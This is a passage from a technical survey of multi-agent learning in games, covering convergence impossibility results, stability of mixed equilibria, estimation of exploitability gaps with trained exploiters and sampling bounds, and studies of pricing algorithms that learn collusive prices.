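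The proof uses the fact that the loop has a hole and the space of profiles does not. The strict definition, described below, requires that play starting near any part of the loop stays near the loop, and that after enough time every profile has moved into a thin band around it. The band also has a hole, and a continuous rule cannot create a hole, so no such rule meets the definition. Similarly, if a continuous flow on a disc pulls every point near the rim towards it and keeps those points close, some point further inside never gets to the rim. For rules that can also run backwards in time, the paper shows that if the loop attracts nearby play in this way, the rule has a fixed point that is not an equilibrium, where the rule's own residue is zero but the gap is positive.

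Milionis and colleagues define convergence by requiring a learning rule's chain recurrent set to be exactly the set of equilibria. A profile belongs to the chain recurrent set if play that starts there can return to it by following the rule, with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. In the loop game, consider a rule that heads straight for one chosen equilibrium and stops at any equilibrium it meets. Every path ends at an equilibrium, but the rule fails the test because some profiles that aren't equilibria are also chain recurrent. From such a profile, the rule leads to an equilibrium, small jumps can carry play along the loop to a distant equilibrium and then just off it, and the rule then brings play back to the start.

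A similar result holds for ε-Nash equilibria. With payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the set of ε-Nash equilibria of this game has a hole for ε up to at least 0.09, and the hole closes somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12. For smaller ε, such as 0.03, the result also covers every game with nearly the same payoffs, so it is not limited to isolated games. But the definition of convergence is even more demanding here, since it requires every ε-Nash equilibrium to be chain recurrent. A learning rule that led from every starting point to one exact equilibrium would not meet this definition, because play would pass through other ε-Nash equilibria and not return to them. The theorem therefore does not show that learners must keep an ε-Nash gap above 0.09.

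### Convergent rules that are too hard to compute

Biggar and colleagues stress that the impossibility theorem depends on this strict definition and on a degenerate game, one whose payoffs coincide in ways that a small random change would destroy. Milionis and colleagues themselves construct a convergent rule for every non-degenerate game. Under this rule, play moves straight towards a fixed equilibrium y at a speed proportional to the total gap, so it stops only at an equilibrium. The speed is therefore an exact measure of the total gap, but the players have to know y before they start.

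Biggar and colleagues show that this difficulty is serious for two families of convergent rules. In the first family, play moves in a straight line toward one equilibrium. An efficient program for a single step would reveal that line, and Biggar and colleagues prove that the line can be searched for an equilibrium in polynomial time. Every problem in PPAD would then have an efficient algorithm. Rules in the second family divide the strategy space into regions that each contain an equilibrium, and an efficient program for those rules would have similarly implausible consequences.

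A third result covers any learning rule with a score that changes in the same direction at every step until play reaches an equilibrium. If both the steps and the score were easy to compute for every game, then PPAD would equal CLS, the class of PPAD problems that local search can also solve. Most researchers believe the two classes differ. The total gap of a two-player game is easy to compute, so unless PPAD equals CLS, no rule with easily computed steps can lower the gap in every round of every two-player game until play reaches an equilibrium.

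No one knows whether a rule with efficient steps but no such score could converge in every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that it could not, unless PPAD problems are easy. They also explain why a proof will be hard to find. The usual approach would be to query the supposed rule at a number of profiles and extract an equilibrium from the answers. But someone could answer every query with tiny steps of a standard rule and later fit a convergent rule around those answers. Anyone can compute the standard rule's steps, so the queries would provide no new information.

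### Which equilibria are stable?

An equilibrium is strict if each player has a single best action and plays it. Small deviations leave that action best, so common learning rules return to a strict equilibrium. Mixed equilibria cannot be stable in this sense under gradient ascent. A player's payoff vector does not depend on its own strategy, so the diagonal of the matrix is again zero and the eigenvalues add up to zero. Three games with an even mixture as an equilibrium show the possibilities:

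| Game | Equations near the mixture | Eigenvalues | What small gradient steps do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player matching pennies | a′ = b, b′ = −a | ±i | Circle the mixture |
| Two players who both earn 1 for matching | a′ = b, b′ = a | 1 and −1 | Leave for a pure equilibrium |
| Three-player matching pennies | a′ = b, b′ = c, c′ = −a | −1 and ½ ± 0.87i | Spiral out to a cycle |

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, look for mixed equilibria that learners can still approach. Their condition, uniform stability, requires all eigenvalues to be purely imaginary, and to stay so however each player rescales its own gradient, as long as it still points towards higher payoffs. Of the three games, only two-player matching pennies meets this condition.

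They then study players who move a fraction η of the way to a smoothed best response each round. If the condition holds throughout a region around the equilibrium, this process converges to the smoothed equilibrium at any temperature, provided η is at most a constant times the square of the temperature. Lowering the temperature therefore brings play closer to the Nash equilibrium but slows convergence. If the condition fails at the equilibrium itself, there is a form of smoothing that makes the process unstable at low temperatures, whatever η is.

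In three-player matching pennies, the logit map at temperature τ replaces a deviation of a by b/(2τ), so the real parts of the two rotating eigenvalues are 1/(4τ) − 1. The process therefore settles at the even mixture if τ is above ¼ and η is small enough, and it never does if τ is below ¼. The rule is uncoupled, but its convergence here does not contradict Hart and Mas-Colell, because in the nearby game where player 3 earns r for winning with heads, the smoothed rule stops near the Nash equilibrium but not at it.

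So and Ma also connect stability with the players' welfare. Under mild conditions, if an equilibrium is not uniformly stable, the players can all gain by a joint move, ignoring the part of each player's payoff that the player cannot influence. Failing to converge may then be good for the players. Their conditions exclude three-player matching pennies, because influence in that game runs only one way around the circle. Even so, each player earns about 0.66 per round on average on the cycle produced by small gradient steps, compared with 0.5 at the equilibrium. By contrast, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a strict equilibrium and stable, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

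### When learning settles

Hart and Mas-Colell explain why their theorem does not cover some special classes of games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can work out the opponent's payoffs from their own, so a rule that looks uncoupled has information that it lacks in other games. The same is true in potential games. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that gradient learning in a potential game cannot cycle or become chaotic, and that if it converges, it almost surely reaches a local equilibrium. It still avoids some equilibria, such as the even mixture in the matching game above.

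Games that are close to potential games have a weaker guarantee. Suppose that whenever one player switches, the change in its payoff differs from the change in a shared function φ by at most δ. If players take turns switching between single actions, and switch only when they gain more than δ, φ rises with every switch. There are finitely many combinations of actions, so the switching must stop, and it stops at a δ-Nash equilibrium. Hussain and colleagues' paper on games near zero-sum cites similar results for fictitious play and regularised learning.

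Three-player matching pennies is as far from a potential game as its payoffs allow. Starting from all heads, players 3, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 1 can switch in that order, gaining 1 each time, and end up back at all heads. The gains add up to 6, but the changes in φ around the loop add up to 0, so δ must be at least 1, which is the whole payoff range.

Exploration can also make learning settle. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) gives the temperature condition for Q-learning described earlier, which depends on the largest number of neighbours any player has. On a ring, every player has two neighbours, so the required temperature is the same for 5 players as for 500. If everyone plays against everyone, it rises in proportion to the number of opponents. This qualifies earlier findings that chaos becomes more common as players are added, which assumed that all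 players interact. In three-player matching pennies, the condition requires a temperature four times the threshold calculated above for smoothed best responses. For networks that are only roughly zero-sum, the paper shows how to find the nearest zero-sum network by solving a quadratic optimisation problem. The distance to that network then limits how far play can stray.

### Reading a gap that does not fall

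A gap that stays high may therefore come from the game rather than from a faulty algorithm. Regret helps distinguish these two causes. On the cycle in three-player matching pennies, each player's target shows heads half the time, so a fixed action would earn 0.5 on average. The players earn 0.66, so each player's average regret is about −0.16. They are learning well by that standard, although the gap never falls below 0.33. If regret is high too, the problem is more likely in the learning rule or its code. Another check is to run the same code on a two-player zero-sum game, where the rule has a proven guarantee.

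Another possible cause is a step size that is too large, which one can test by dividing the step size by 10 and running 10 times as many rounds. In two-player matching pennies, gradient ascent with η = 0.1 moves play 5.1% further from the equilibrium over 10 rounds. With η = 0.01, it moves play only 0.5% further over 100 rounds, so the large steps caused most of the drift. In three-player matching pennies, the rotating part of the deviation grows by 69% with the larger step size and 65% with the smaller one. Smaller steps trace almost the same spiral more slowly, and no step size will bring gradient ascent to the equilibrium in this game.

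## How are the measures estimated in games too large to solve?

Computing the exact gap requires the whole payoff table or a full pass through the game tree, and neither is feasible in large games. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, cite an estimate that the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu has at least 10⁵³ information sets, the situations a player can tell apart. Each contains on average about 10²³ states that look the same to the player.

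### How far exact computation reaches

Until recently, researchers mostly computed exact gaps in toy games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released programs that do it for five two-player games with 6 to 27 million information sets. Four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which the players cannot see each other's moves, and the fifth is Liar's Dice. The computation has three steps:

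1. Turn each player's strategy into a list with one number for every sequence of that player's own actions, giving the probability that the player makes all those choices. This description is about 1,000 times smaller than the game tree.
2. Compute what each sequence earns against the opponent's list, generating payoffs when they are needed instead of storing them.
3. Work backwards from the last decisions to the first, taking the best action at each information set.

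Computing a best response takes 11 to 47 seconds on a 24-core processor. The OpenSpiel library's general routine ran out of memory on all five games.

Before measuring a neural network's play, researchers must turn the network into a complete strategy. *NashDreamer* (2026), whose method learns a model of the game, does this by querying the network at every information set of the true game. It then computes best responses in the true game too, because best responses in the learned model would only show how close play is to an equilibrium of that model.

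Rudolph and colleagues compared exact gaps across 7,000 training runs and found that methods designed around game theory, including regularised Nash dynamics, did not reach lower gaps than ordinary policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly towards higher payoffs. Many researchers had assumed that the ordinary methods do badly in games with hidden information. Each run lasted only 10 million steps and four of the five games are alike, so the ranking may differ in longer runs or other games.

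Fan and Farina computed exact gaps in three games with 23 to 52 million information sets, and their method's average deviation gain was at least 15% lower than that of tuned competitors. For Dou Dizhu and no-limit Texas hold'em, they could report only match results. Their program beat an earlier Dou Dizhu program by 0.152 points per game and won 33 ± 19 milliblinds per hand against a strong poker program.

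Match results give little information about the gap. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy only ties on average with a player who always chooses rock, although that player is easy to beat. *Approximate exploitability* reports a similar case in Leduc poker, where a strategy very close to equilibrium beat a weak learned agent by 0.72 per game, only about 30% of what a best response would have won.

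### Training an exploiter

When an exact best response is out of reach, researchers train one:

1. Freeze the strategies of all players.
2. Let one player learn against the others. Because the others no longer change, this is an ordinary learning problem with a single learner.
3. Play many games with the trained player, called the exploiter, and subtract what the frozen strategy earns in the same position.
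4. Repeat for every player, and report the largest gain or the sum.

Apart from sampling error, the result is a lower bound on the gap, because no exploiter earns more than a best response. If the exploiter's payoff is within δ of a best response's, the true gain is at most δ above the reported one. But in a large game nobody knows δ, so a reported gain near zero can mean either that the true gain is small or that the exploiter is weak.

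*Approximate exploitability* tested this in two-player poker against three simple strategies whose true total gaps are known. Its exploiter combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, sampling the opponent's hidden cards with the probabilities that the frozen strategy implies. The paper compares this exploiter with local best response, an older poker method that looks only a short way ahead and then assumes the opponent always calls.

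| Frozen strategy | True total gap, in big blinds per game | Share found by the learned exploiter | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
| Random | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each of the two exploiters missed about a third of the gain against one opponent, but the better one always found at least 98.9%. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies games with up to thousands of agents, therefore trains three exploiters with different methods and reports the best result. All the agents share one policy, so only one needs to deviate.

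The chess results in *Approximate exploitability* show how an exploiter can fail. The exploiter beat a version of the chess program AlphaZero saved after 50,000 training steps, but none saved after 100,000 steps or more. The paper suggests it never won a game against the later versions and so had no wins to learn from. Those versions were probably still beatable, since their networks without search could not beat the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish.

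In Go, the exploiter found a way to beat AlphaZero however long AlphaZero searched, although more search made the weakness harder to find. It steered games towards positions that AlphaZero wrongly judged to be won. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win, but the programmed scoring rules left them on the board. A gap therefore depends on the rules as programmed, including any the designers did not think about.

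The amount of training needed to find a weakness also helps show how hard an agent is to exploit. A chess program that loses to a single clever line of play and one that always resigns have the same worst case, but the first is much harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses exploiters to track an agent's progress in three-player Liar's Poker, training one exploiter at a time against two frozen copies of the agent. The exploiter earned about 1.0 per round against a version saved early in training and about 0.25 against later versions. The agent had become harder for that kind of learner to exploit, but a better learner might have earned more.

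Testing an exploiter against strategies whose gaps are known gives some idea of its quality. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) does this in takeover auctions small enough for exact computation. It mixes an equilibrium with random play in different proportions to get strategies with known gaps, then trains five exploiters against each. Random variation between simulated games hides gains below about 0.010, so the paper treats an estimate of 0.000 in a larger auction as "below 0.010". This assumes that the exploiter works as well in the larger auction, and the paper calls its estimate a lower bound that does not certify a Nash equilibrium.

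### Following a moving target

An exploiter trained against one round's strategies can become useless soon afterwards, because best responses can jump when the other players' strategies change slightly.

*ApproxED* offers two remedies. One is a network that takes the whole strategy profile as input and returns a response for each player, so it can reproduce earlier responses. The other keeps several candidate responses and uses whichever has the highest payoff at the current profile.

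*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) deals with the computation required instead. It improves policy space response oracles (PSRO), a method that builds up a collection of strategies and, in each iteration, trains an exploiter, a new approximate best response to the current mixture of those strategies. The improved version updates the mixture many times while each exploiter is still learning. It has no guarantee, because the exploiter may lag behind the mixture.

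### Why noise makes the gap look too large

Sampling error tends to make the estimated deviation gain too large, whereas a weak exploiter makes it too small. Suppose a player has ten actions, and each pays 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise, so the true deviation gain is zero. If each action is played 100 times, its average payoff typically misses ½ by about 0.05. The largest of the ten averages exceeds ½ by about 0.077 on average, so the estimated gain is about 0.077 even at an exact equilibrium. With 10,000 plays per action, it falls to about 0.0077. With 1,000 actions and 100 plays each, it is about 0.16.

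Choosing the best action with one batch of plays and estimating its payoff with a fresh batch removes this upward bias. In the example, the estimate is then zero on average. But the estimate is too low on average when the first batch picks the wrong action. Suppose one of the ten actions pays 0.55 on average and the player uses one of the others, so the true gain from switching is 0.05. With 100 plays per action in each batch, the single-batch estimate averages about 0.087 and the two-batch estimate about 0.017, because the first batch finds the better action only about a third of the time.

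The upward bias is worst when each estimate uses a single draw of the opponents' actions. In three-player matching pennies, the even mixture is an exact equilibrium in which each player earns ½ on average. Player 1's best reply to a single draw of player 2's side earns 1, so player 1 seems to gain ½. The same happens for the other two players, so the estimated total gap is 1.5 when the true gap is 0. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* shows the same effect in the game of Chicken, where the sampled total gap does not reveal the mixed equilibrium at all.

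Choosing among exploiters or training runs creates the same problem. If three exploiters are equally good and the same 1,000 games are used both to pick the best and to score it, the score is too high by about 2.7% of the payoffs' standard deviation on average. Similarly, the lowest of many noisy gaps tends to be too low. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings for each method in each game and kept the best five, then avoided this error by running those again with ten new random seeds.

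Under bandit feedback, learners also have few samples of the actions they rarely play. Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, correct for this by dividing each adjustment to an action's estimated payoff by the probability of playing that action. This makes the adjustments right on average, but if a player uses an action 1% of the time, its adjustments and their noise are multiplied by 100. Their guarantee for reaching an ε-Nash equilibrium needs slightly more than 1/ε⁸ rounds, up to a constant, compared with 1/ε² when players see everything. Halving ε multiplies the number of rounds in the guarantee by at least 256 instead of 4.

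### Confidence bounds for a simulated game

In empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers replace a large game with a table of average payoffs from simulated matches between a few chosen strategies. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of such averages. If N independent payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses the true mean by more than ε is at most 2 · exp(−2Nε²). This leads to a bound on the gap:

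1. Let the table have K averages, and let α be the accepted probability of error. With probability at least 1 − α, every average is within ε = √(ln(2K/α) ÷ (2N)) of its true value.
2. Each entry of a player's payoff vector is a weighted average of table entries, so its error is at most ε. The same holds for the player's current payoff.
3. A deviation gain is the difference between the largest entry and the current payoff, so its error is at most 2ε.

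The bound covers every profile at once, including an equilibrium calculated from the noisy table itself. For two players with ten strategies each, the table has 200 averages. With 1,000 matches per pair of strategies and α = 0.05, each estimated gain is within 0.134 of its true value. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 180,000 matches per pair, or 18 million in all.

The bound covers only deviations to strategies in the table. McAleer and colleagues give an example with two players and three strategies each. Each player starts with one strategy in the table, and the total gap in the full game is 2. Both players then add a best response. The equilibrium of the new table uses only the added strategies. Its gap is zero within the table, but its total gap in the full game is 4. Playing each player's two strategies with probabilities ⅔ and ⅓ would have reduced the total gap to 4/3.

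### A loss that sampling does not bias

*Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* avoids the maximum altogether. Its loss is

L(x) = the sum over all players i of ηᵢ · (length of player i's projected gradient)²,

where the ηᵢ are positive weights, and the projected gradient is the payoff vector with its average subtracted from every entry. Subtracting an average is a linear operation, so a noisy payoff vector that is right on average gives a projected gradient that is right on average.

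Squaring a single estimate would bring the bias back, but multiplying two independent estimates avoids this. If Y₁ and Y₂ are independent with mean μ, the mean of Y₁ · Y₂ is μ². For player 1 in three-player matching pennies at (0.6, 0.7, 0.5), one draw of player 2's coin gives the projected gradient (½, −½) for heads or (−½, ½) for tails. Its squared length is always ½, whatever player 2's strategy is. With two independent draws, the dot product of the gradients is ½ if the coins agree, which has probability 0.58, and −½ if they differ. The average is ½ · 0.58 − ½ · 0.42 = 0.08, the squared length of player 1's true projected gradient.

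If every weight is 1, the paper's bound is gap ≤ √(2n · L). It follows from the earlier bound on each player's gain in terms of the length of the projected gradient. In the running example L is 0.10, so the bound is 0.77. The actual gap is 0.16 and the total gap is 0.26. A version with an entropy bonus needs no extra samples, because each player knows its own strategy and can compute the bonus exactly.

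Sampling greatly reduces the number of payoffs needed when there are many players. For 20 players with ten actions each, computing the loss exactly requires 2 × 10²¹ payoffs. One unbiased estimate needs 400 if each player tries all its actions against two draws of the others' actions. It needs only 40 if each player also samples its own action, but the possible range of the estimate is then 100 times wider.

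An unbiased loss is useful for guiding a search because stochastic gradient descent can minimize it using noisy estimates. This approach did better than previous methods in some of the paper's test games. In Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields, it reached a low gap but slowed down at saddle points.

The loss is less useful for certifying the final result, because the bound takes its square root. In three-player matching pennies, certifying a gap of at most 0.01 requires showing that the loss is at most 0.00005, even with the tighter bound √(2L). If the estimated loss is zero, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 5 billion pairs of draws to show this with 95% confidence. Estimating the six action payoffs directly takes about 110,000 draws per action.

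### Games with states

In a Markov game, the players' actions determine both their rewards and the next state, such as the next positions of several robots. A policy gives a player's action probabilities in every state. Each stage of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ below 1. Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, call a profile of policies an ε-stationary Nash equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε in expected total discounted reward, averaged over the possible starting states, by switching to another policy.

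*Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data* (Pérolat, Strub and colleagues, 2017) uses a stricter definition that limits the gain from every starting state. Suppose a player could gain 10 in a state that occurs only as the start of one game in 1,000. This adds 0.01 to the gain averaged over starting states, but the full 10 counts under the strict definition.

Bellman residuals are fixed-point residues of maps on values rather than on strategies. Let v be a list of numbers, one for each state, which estimates what player i will earn from that state on. Two maps update the list:

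- **The policy map** replaces v(s) with the expected reward in state s plus γ times the expected v of the next state, when everyone follows the current policies.
- **The best-response map** does the same, except that player i chooses the best action in s while the others keep their policies.

Both maps are contractions with factor γ. The fixed point of the policy map is what player i earns now, and the fixed point of the best-response map is what it would earn with a best response. The difference between them is the deviation gain. By the earlier bound for contractions, v lies within residue ÷ (1 − γ) of each fixed point, so

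deviation gain ≤ (policy residual + best-response residual) ÷ (1 − γ),

where each residual is the largest change in any state. If γ is 0.99 and both residuals are 0.001, no player can gain more than 0.2. Rewards between 0 and 1 can add up to 100 in such a game, so this is 0.2% of the range. If v is exactly what the player earns now, the policy residual is zero and the other residual is the most that the player could gain by changing one action once. A policy that cannot improve by more than 0.001 in any single stage could therefore still improve by up to 0.1 overall.

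A learner with recorded data can't check every state, so Pérolat and colleagues bound averages instead. They define a weak ε-Nash equilibrium by averaging the deviation gains over players and states. For root-mean-square averages, the theorem gives

average gain ≤ √(2C) ÷ (1 − γ) · (combined average residual),

where C measures how much more often some policies could visit a state than the data does. If C is 100 and γ is 0.99, the factor is about 1,400, and a combined residual of 0.001 limits the average gain only to 1.4. If the data omit a state that play can reach, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

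A squared residual estimated from one sampled next state is too large on average, because the estimate includes the variance of that state's value. Squaring a sampled gradient causes the same problem. Pérolat and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated games with deterministic transitions, where the next state adds no such variance.

### What each measure costs

In a one-shot game with a payoff table, the gap and the natural residual take nearly the same amount of computation. Both require every player's payoff vector, followed by a maximum for the gap or a projection for the residual. In a game with many stages, the gap takes more computation than a residue. A residue requires one update per player, while a gap requires a best response per player, and computing a best response involves planning over every way the game could continue.

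Computing an exact best response in Leduc poker takes 30 microseconds, but the exploiter in *Approximate exploitability* took 150 seconds, about 5 million times as long. For chess and Go, the exploiter used 64 specialised chips to play games and 4 to train its network for a day. *Approximate exploitability* recommends exact computation wherever it is feasible.

The learners already compute the change in strategies from one round to the next, so measuring it takes no extra computation. But if they work from samples, the measured change includes noise. Suppose players at the even mixture in matching pennies take gradient steps with η = 0.1, using one draw of the opponent's coin per round. Each player's probability of heads moves by 0.05 in every round, even though the profile is an exact equilibrium and the true residue is zero. Averaging 100 draws before each step reduces the typical movement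 to about 0.005.

| Measure | Main cost | What the number bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gap, payoff table | n payoff vectors, each an average over the others' actions | The gap exactly |
| Exact gap, game tree | A pass through the tree or a compact version of it for each player | The gap exactly |
| Learned exploiter | A full training run for each player, or one if all share a policy | The gap from below, apart from sampling error |
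| Projected-gradient loss | 2 · n · m payoffs per sample | The gap from above, often loosely |
| Bellman residuals | One update of each player's values in every state | The gap from above if they cover all states; an average gain if they cover only the data |
| Change per round | Nothing extra | The gap from above for some rules, such as projected gradient ascent with exact payoffs |

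## What do experiments find when stability and equilibrium are checked separately?

Researchers have tested pricing algorithms, learners in small games and language models for stability, equilibrium or both. In repeated games, the result of the equilibrium test depends on whether the gap is measured over a single round or the whole game.

### Pricing algorithms that stop changing

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies whether pricing software can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between firms. In its experiments, Q-learning algorithms set prices against each other in a standard model of a market with few firms. Each algorithm keeps a score for every price given the recent history of prices, and usually charges the price with the highest score. The researchers counted a run as converged once the highest-scoring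 price for every history had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. They then tested separately whether the strategies were best responses to each other.

The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Their strategies punished a price cut for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices.

An algorithm can stop changing simply because it has stopped trying other prices, which is why a separate equilibrium check matters. Suppose an algorithm charges price A, which earns 0.6 per period. Price B would earn 1, but its score is only 0.5 because it did badly early in training. Each trial of B moves its score a tenth of the way towards 1, so B overtakes A after three trials. If the algorithm tries B once in 200,000 periods on average, only about 1.4% of 100,000-period windows contain at least three trials. The algorithm would almost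 always pass the convergence test, although it could gain 0.4 per period by switching. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites a study by Abada and Lambin that attributes seemingly collusive results to imperfect exploration of this kind.

More exploration alone would not solve the problem. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a rival who sets prices at random never punishes a price cut, so an algorithm cannot learn to collude while its rival is mostly exploring. The algorithms have to spend enough time charging their best-scoring prices, and collusion then takes about a million periods to emerge, or about 114 years at one price change per hour.

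### The same prices with different gaps

Observed prices do not show whether the strategies behind them are in equilibrium. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1 and a lone defector earns 3. Let each round count 0.95 times as much as the one before, and compare two pairs of players who cooperate in every round:

- In one pair, both players cooperate whatever happens. Either of them could gain 1 in every round by defecting.
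- In the other pair, both players defect forever once anyone has defected. A defector gains 1 once and then loses 1 in every later round, a loss worth 19 in total. Neither player can gain.

*Learning to Charge More* proves a similar result for pricing. Firms that charge a high price unconditionally are not in equilibrium unless that price is an equilibrium of the one-period game. Firms that punish any price cut forever are in equilibrium if they care enough about the future.

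Researchers can distinguish stability from equilibrium by forcing a deviation. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) trained two pricing agents until they converged, forced one to lower its price for a single period, and recorded both agents' responses, averaged over 80 runs. Prices rose gradually back to the collusive level, though some reactions were hard to explain. In one case, the second agent lowered its price again when keeping it steady should have earned more.

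Observing a punishment does not prove equilibrium, because the punishment may be too weak. In the prisoner's dilemma above, one round of mutual defection lowers a defector's payoff by 0.95, which is less than the 1 gained by defecting. Two rounds lower it by 1.85, which makes defecting unprofitable. Checking whether a punishment is strong enough requires comparing the learned strategies' payoffs with those of a best response. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) does this with a measure called the Q-loss. For platforms that set prices for both buyers and sellers, the learned strategies earned close to the best-response payoff.

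Prices in that study could keep changing after learning had finished. In one run, the buyers' price followed a four-period cycle in which it started above the competitive level, fell to it in two steps and then jumped back up. A strategy that responds to past prices can stay fixed while the prices it produces keep cycling, so checking whether prices had settled would not have shown that the strategies had converged.

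### Which outcomes last

A run that looks settled may also be in a long transition. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) studies pricing algorithms that cannot condition on past prices, so they cannot punish rivals for undercutting. These algorithms may still collude for a long time, but the paper proves that with enough exploration, collusion eventually breaks down with probability one, and only the Nash equilibrium is stable in the long run.

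Algorithms with memory can reach the opposite result. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study players who form beliefs about each other's strategies and play a smoothed best response to them. Learning proceeds in long blocks of rounds:

1. The players keep their strategies fixed for the whole block.
2. At the end, each player may test whether its beliefs fit what it observed.
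3. If the beliefs fail the test, the player draws new ones at random.
4. If they pass, the player still draws new ones with a small probability ξ^f(V), where V is the payoff it expects and f is an increasing function.

The test in step 2 in effect checks a fixed-point residue, because a profile is close to a fixed point of the smoothed best-response map when every player's beliefs are close to the others' actual strategies. Wang and Wu use this to prove that, as exploration and testing errors shrink to zero, learning spends almost all its time at approximate Nash equilibria.

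Step 4 determines which equilibrium lasts. With ξ = 0.01 and f(V) = V, a player who expects a payoff of 1 explores after about 1% of passed tests, and one who expects 2 explores after about 0.01%. The player with the lowest payoff is the most likely to disrupt the current state, so learning favours equilibria with the highest minimum payoff.

In a repeated market where firms choose how much to produce, this leads to collusion. Wang and Wu prove that if the firms are patient, remember enough and observe each other accurately enough, every long-run outcome gives each firm more than its one-period equilibrium profit. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. These outcomes have a small gap in the repeated game, so neither a small residue nor a small gap is evidence of competition. Detecting collusion requires comparing profits with those in the one-period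 equilibrium.

### How often learning settles in random games

Bichler and colleagues ask whether they can predict from one number if learning will converge. They list what each player would gain or lose by every possible switch of action, and split this list into two parts. In the potential part, each gain or loss equals the change in a single function shared by all players. The rest is harmonic in the earlier sense, with the same weight for every player. Their number, "potentialness", measures how much of the game is potential, on a scale from 0 to 1.

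In simulations, learning rarely converged in games with potentialness below 0.4 and mostly converged above 0.6. Average potentialness fell as the number of players or actions grew, and games of the same size became more alike. Sanders and colleagues (2018) argue that chaos is typical of general matrix games.

We can see why potentialness falls by counting. Let n players have m actions each. A shared function has mⁿ values, one of which is arbitrary because adding a constant changes no gain. The players' gains contain n · mⁿ⁻¹ · (m − 1) independent numbers, since each player has m − 1 payoff differences for every combination of the others' actions. If all payoffs are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the potential part's average share of the squared length of the list is the ratio of these counts:

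(mⁿ − 1) ÷ (n · mⁿ⁻¹ · (m − 1)).

| Players | Actions each | Average potential share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 |

With two players, the share never falls below one half for any number of actions, but it approaches zero as players are added. Its standard deviation falls from 0.25 in the smallest game to 0.008 in the largest. The share is a fraction of squared length, so it can't be compared directly with the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6.

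Three-player matching pennies lies exactly halfway on the potentialness scale. It has 12 possible switches, and each changes the switching player's payoff by 1. Six of them lead out of the two outcomes where all three players fail, and their payoff changes match the changes in a function that is 0 at those two outcomes and 1 elsewhere. The other six form a loop in which players 3, 2 and 1 switch in turn. The function is constant around this loop, so it accounts for none of the payoff changes there. Standard learning rules fail in this game, as the instability analysis showed, but potentialness alone would not have settled whether they do.

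Potentialness predicted convergence better in economic games. It is very low in all-pay auctions, where every bidder pays, and learning did not converge there. It is much higher in first-price and second-price auctions and in contests where the chance of winning grows with effort, and learning converged in those games. If bidders in the all-pay auction have private valuations, the game has a pure equilibrium and gradient methods can learn it.

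### Settling in the wrong place

*Mutation-bias learning* (Bauer, West and colleagues, 2026) tested four learning rules in games with known equilibria, where players saw only their own payoffs. The simplest rule raises the probability of the action just played in proportion to its payoff and adds a small pull towards a fixed mixture. The second adds a similar pull to a version of Q-learning. The other two were existing methods. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning makes larger adjustments for rarely played actions, and WoLF-PHC learns more slowly when it is winning.

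The experiments compared speeds by counting the rounds before a run stayed within twice its typical final distance from its own long-run average. This tests stability without referring to the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, all four rules needed about 700,000 rounds. In two-player matching pennies, the simplest rule needed about 500,000 rounds and the others were between 1.2 and 2 times faster.

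The ranking changed in versions of rock-paper-scissors with more actions. With five actions, runs of frequency-adjusted Q-learning from different starting points ended up in different regions, and some missed the equilibrium. With nine actions, the Q-learning version of the new rule did the same, and WoLF-PHC seemed to get stuck near the edge of the strategy space. Only the simplest rule still approached the equilibrium, after about 900,000 rounds. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that the others might also have approached it with different learning rates.

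Comparing runs from different starting points is a useful test because the game has only one equilibrium. If runs settle in two places, at least one did not settle at the equilibrium. A single run that settled near the edge could have passed the stability test.

In three-player matching pennies, all four rules failed to reach the equilibrium and seemed to approach a cycle. The pull towards a fixed mixture had a strength of 0.05. With payoffs of 0 and 1, deviations from the equilibrium would grow at a rate of 0.25 without the pull and 0.20 with it, so the pull would have to be five times as strong to stop this growth.

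### Two dynamics compared by their total gap

Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, compare two ways of learning in two-player zero-sum games. One is regularised replicator dynamics, a continuous relative of multiplicative weights with a reference strategy that the learner updates from time to time. The other is the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, under which each probability changes at the rate

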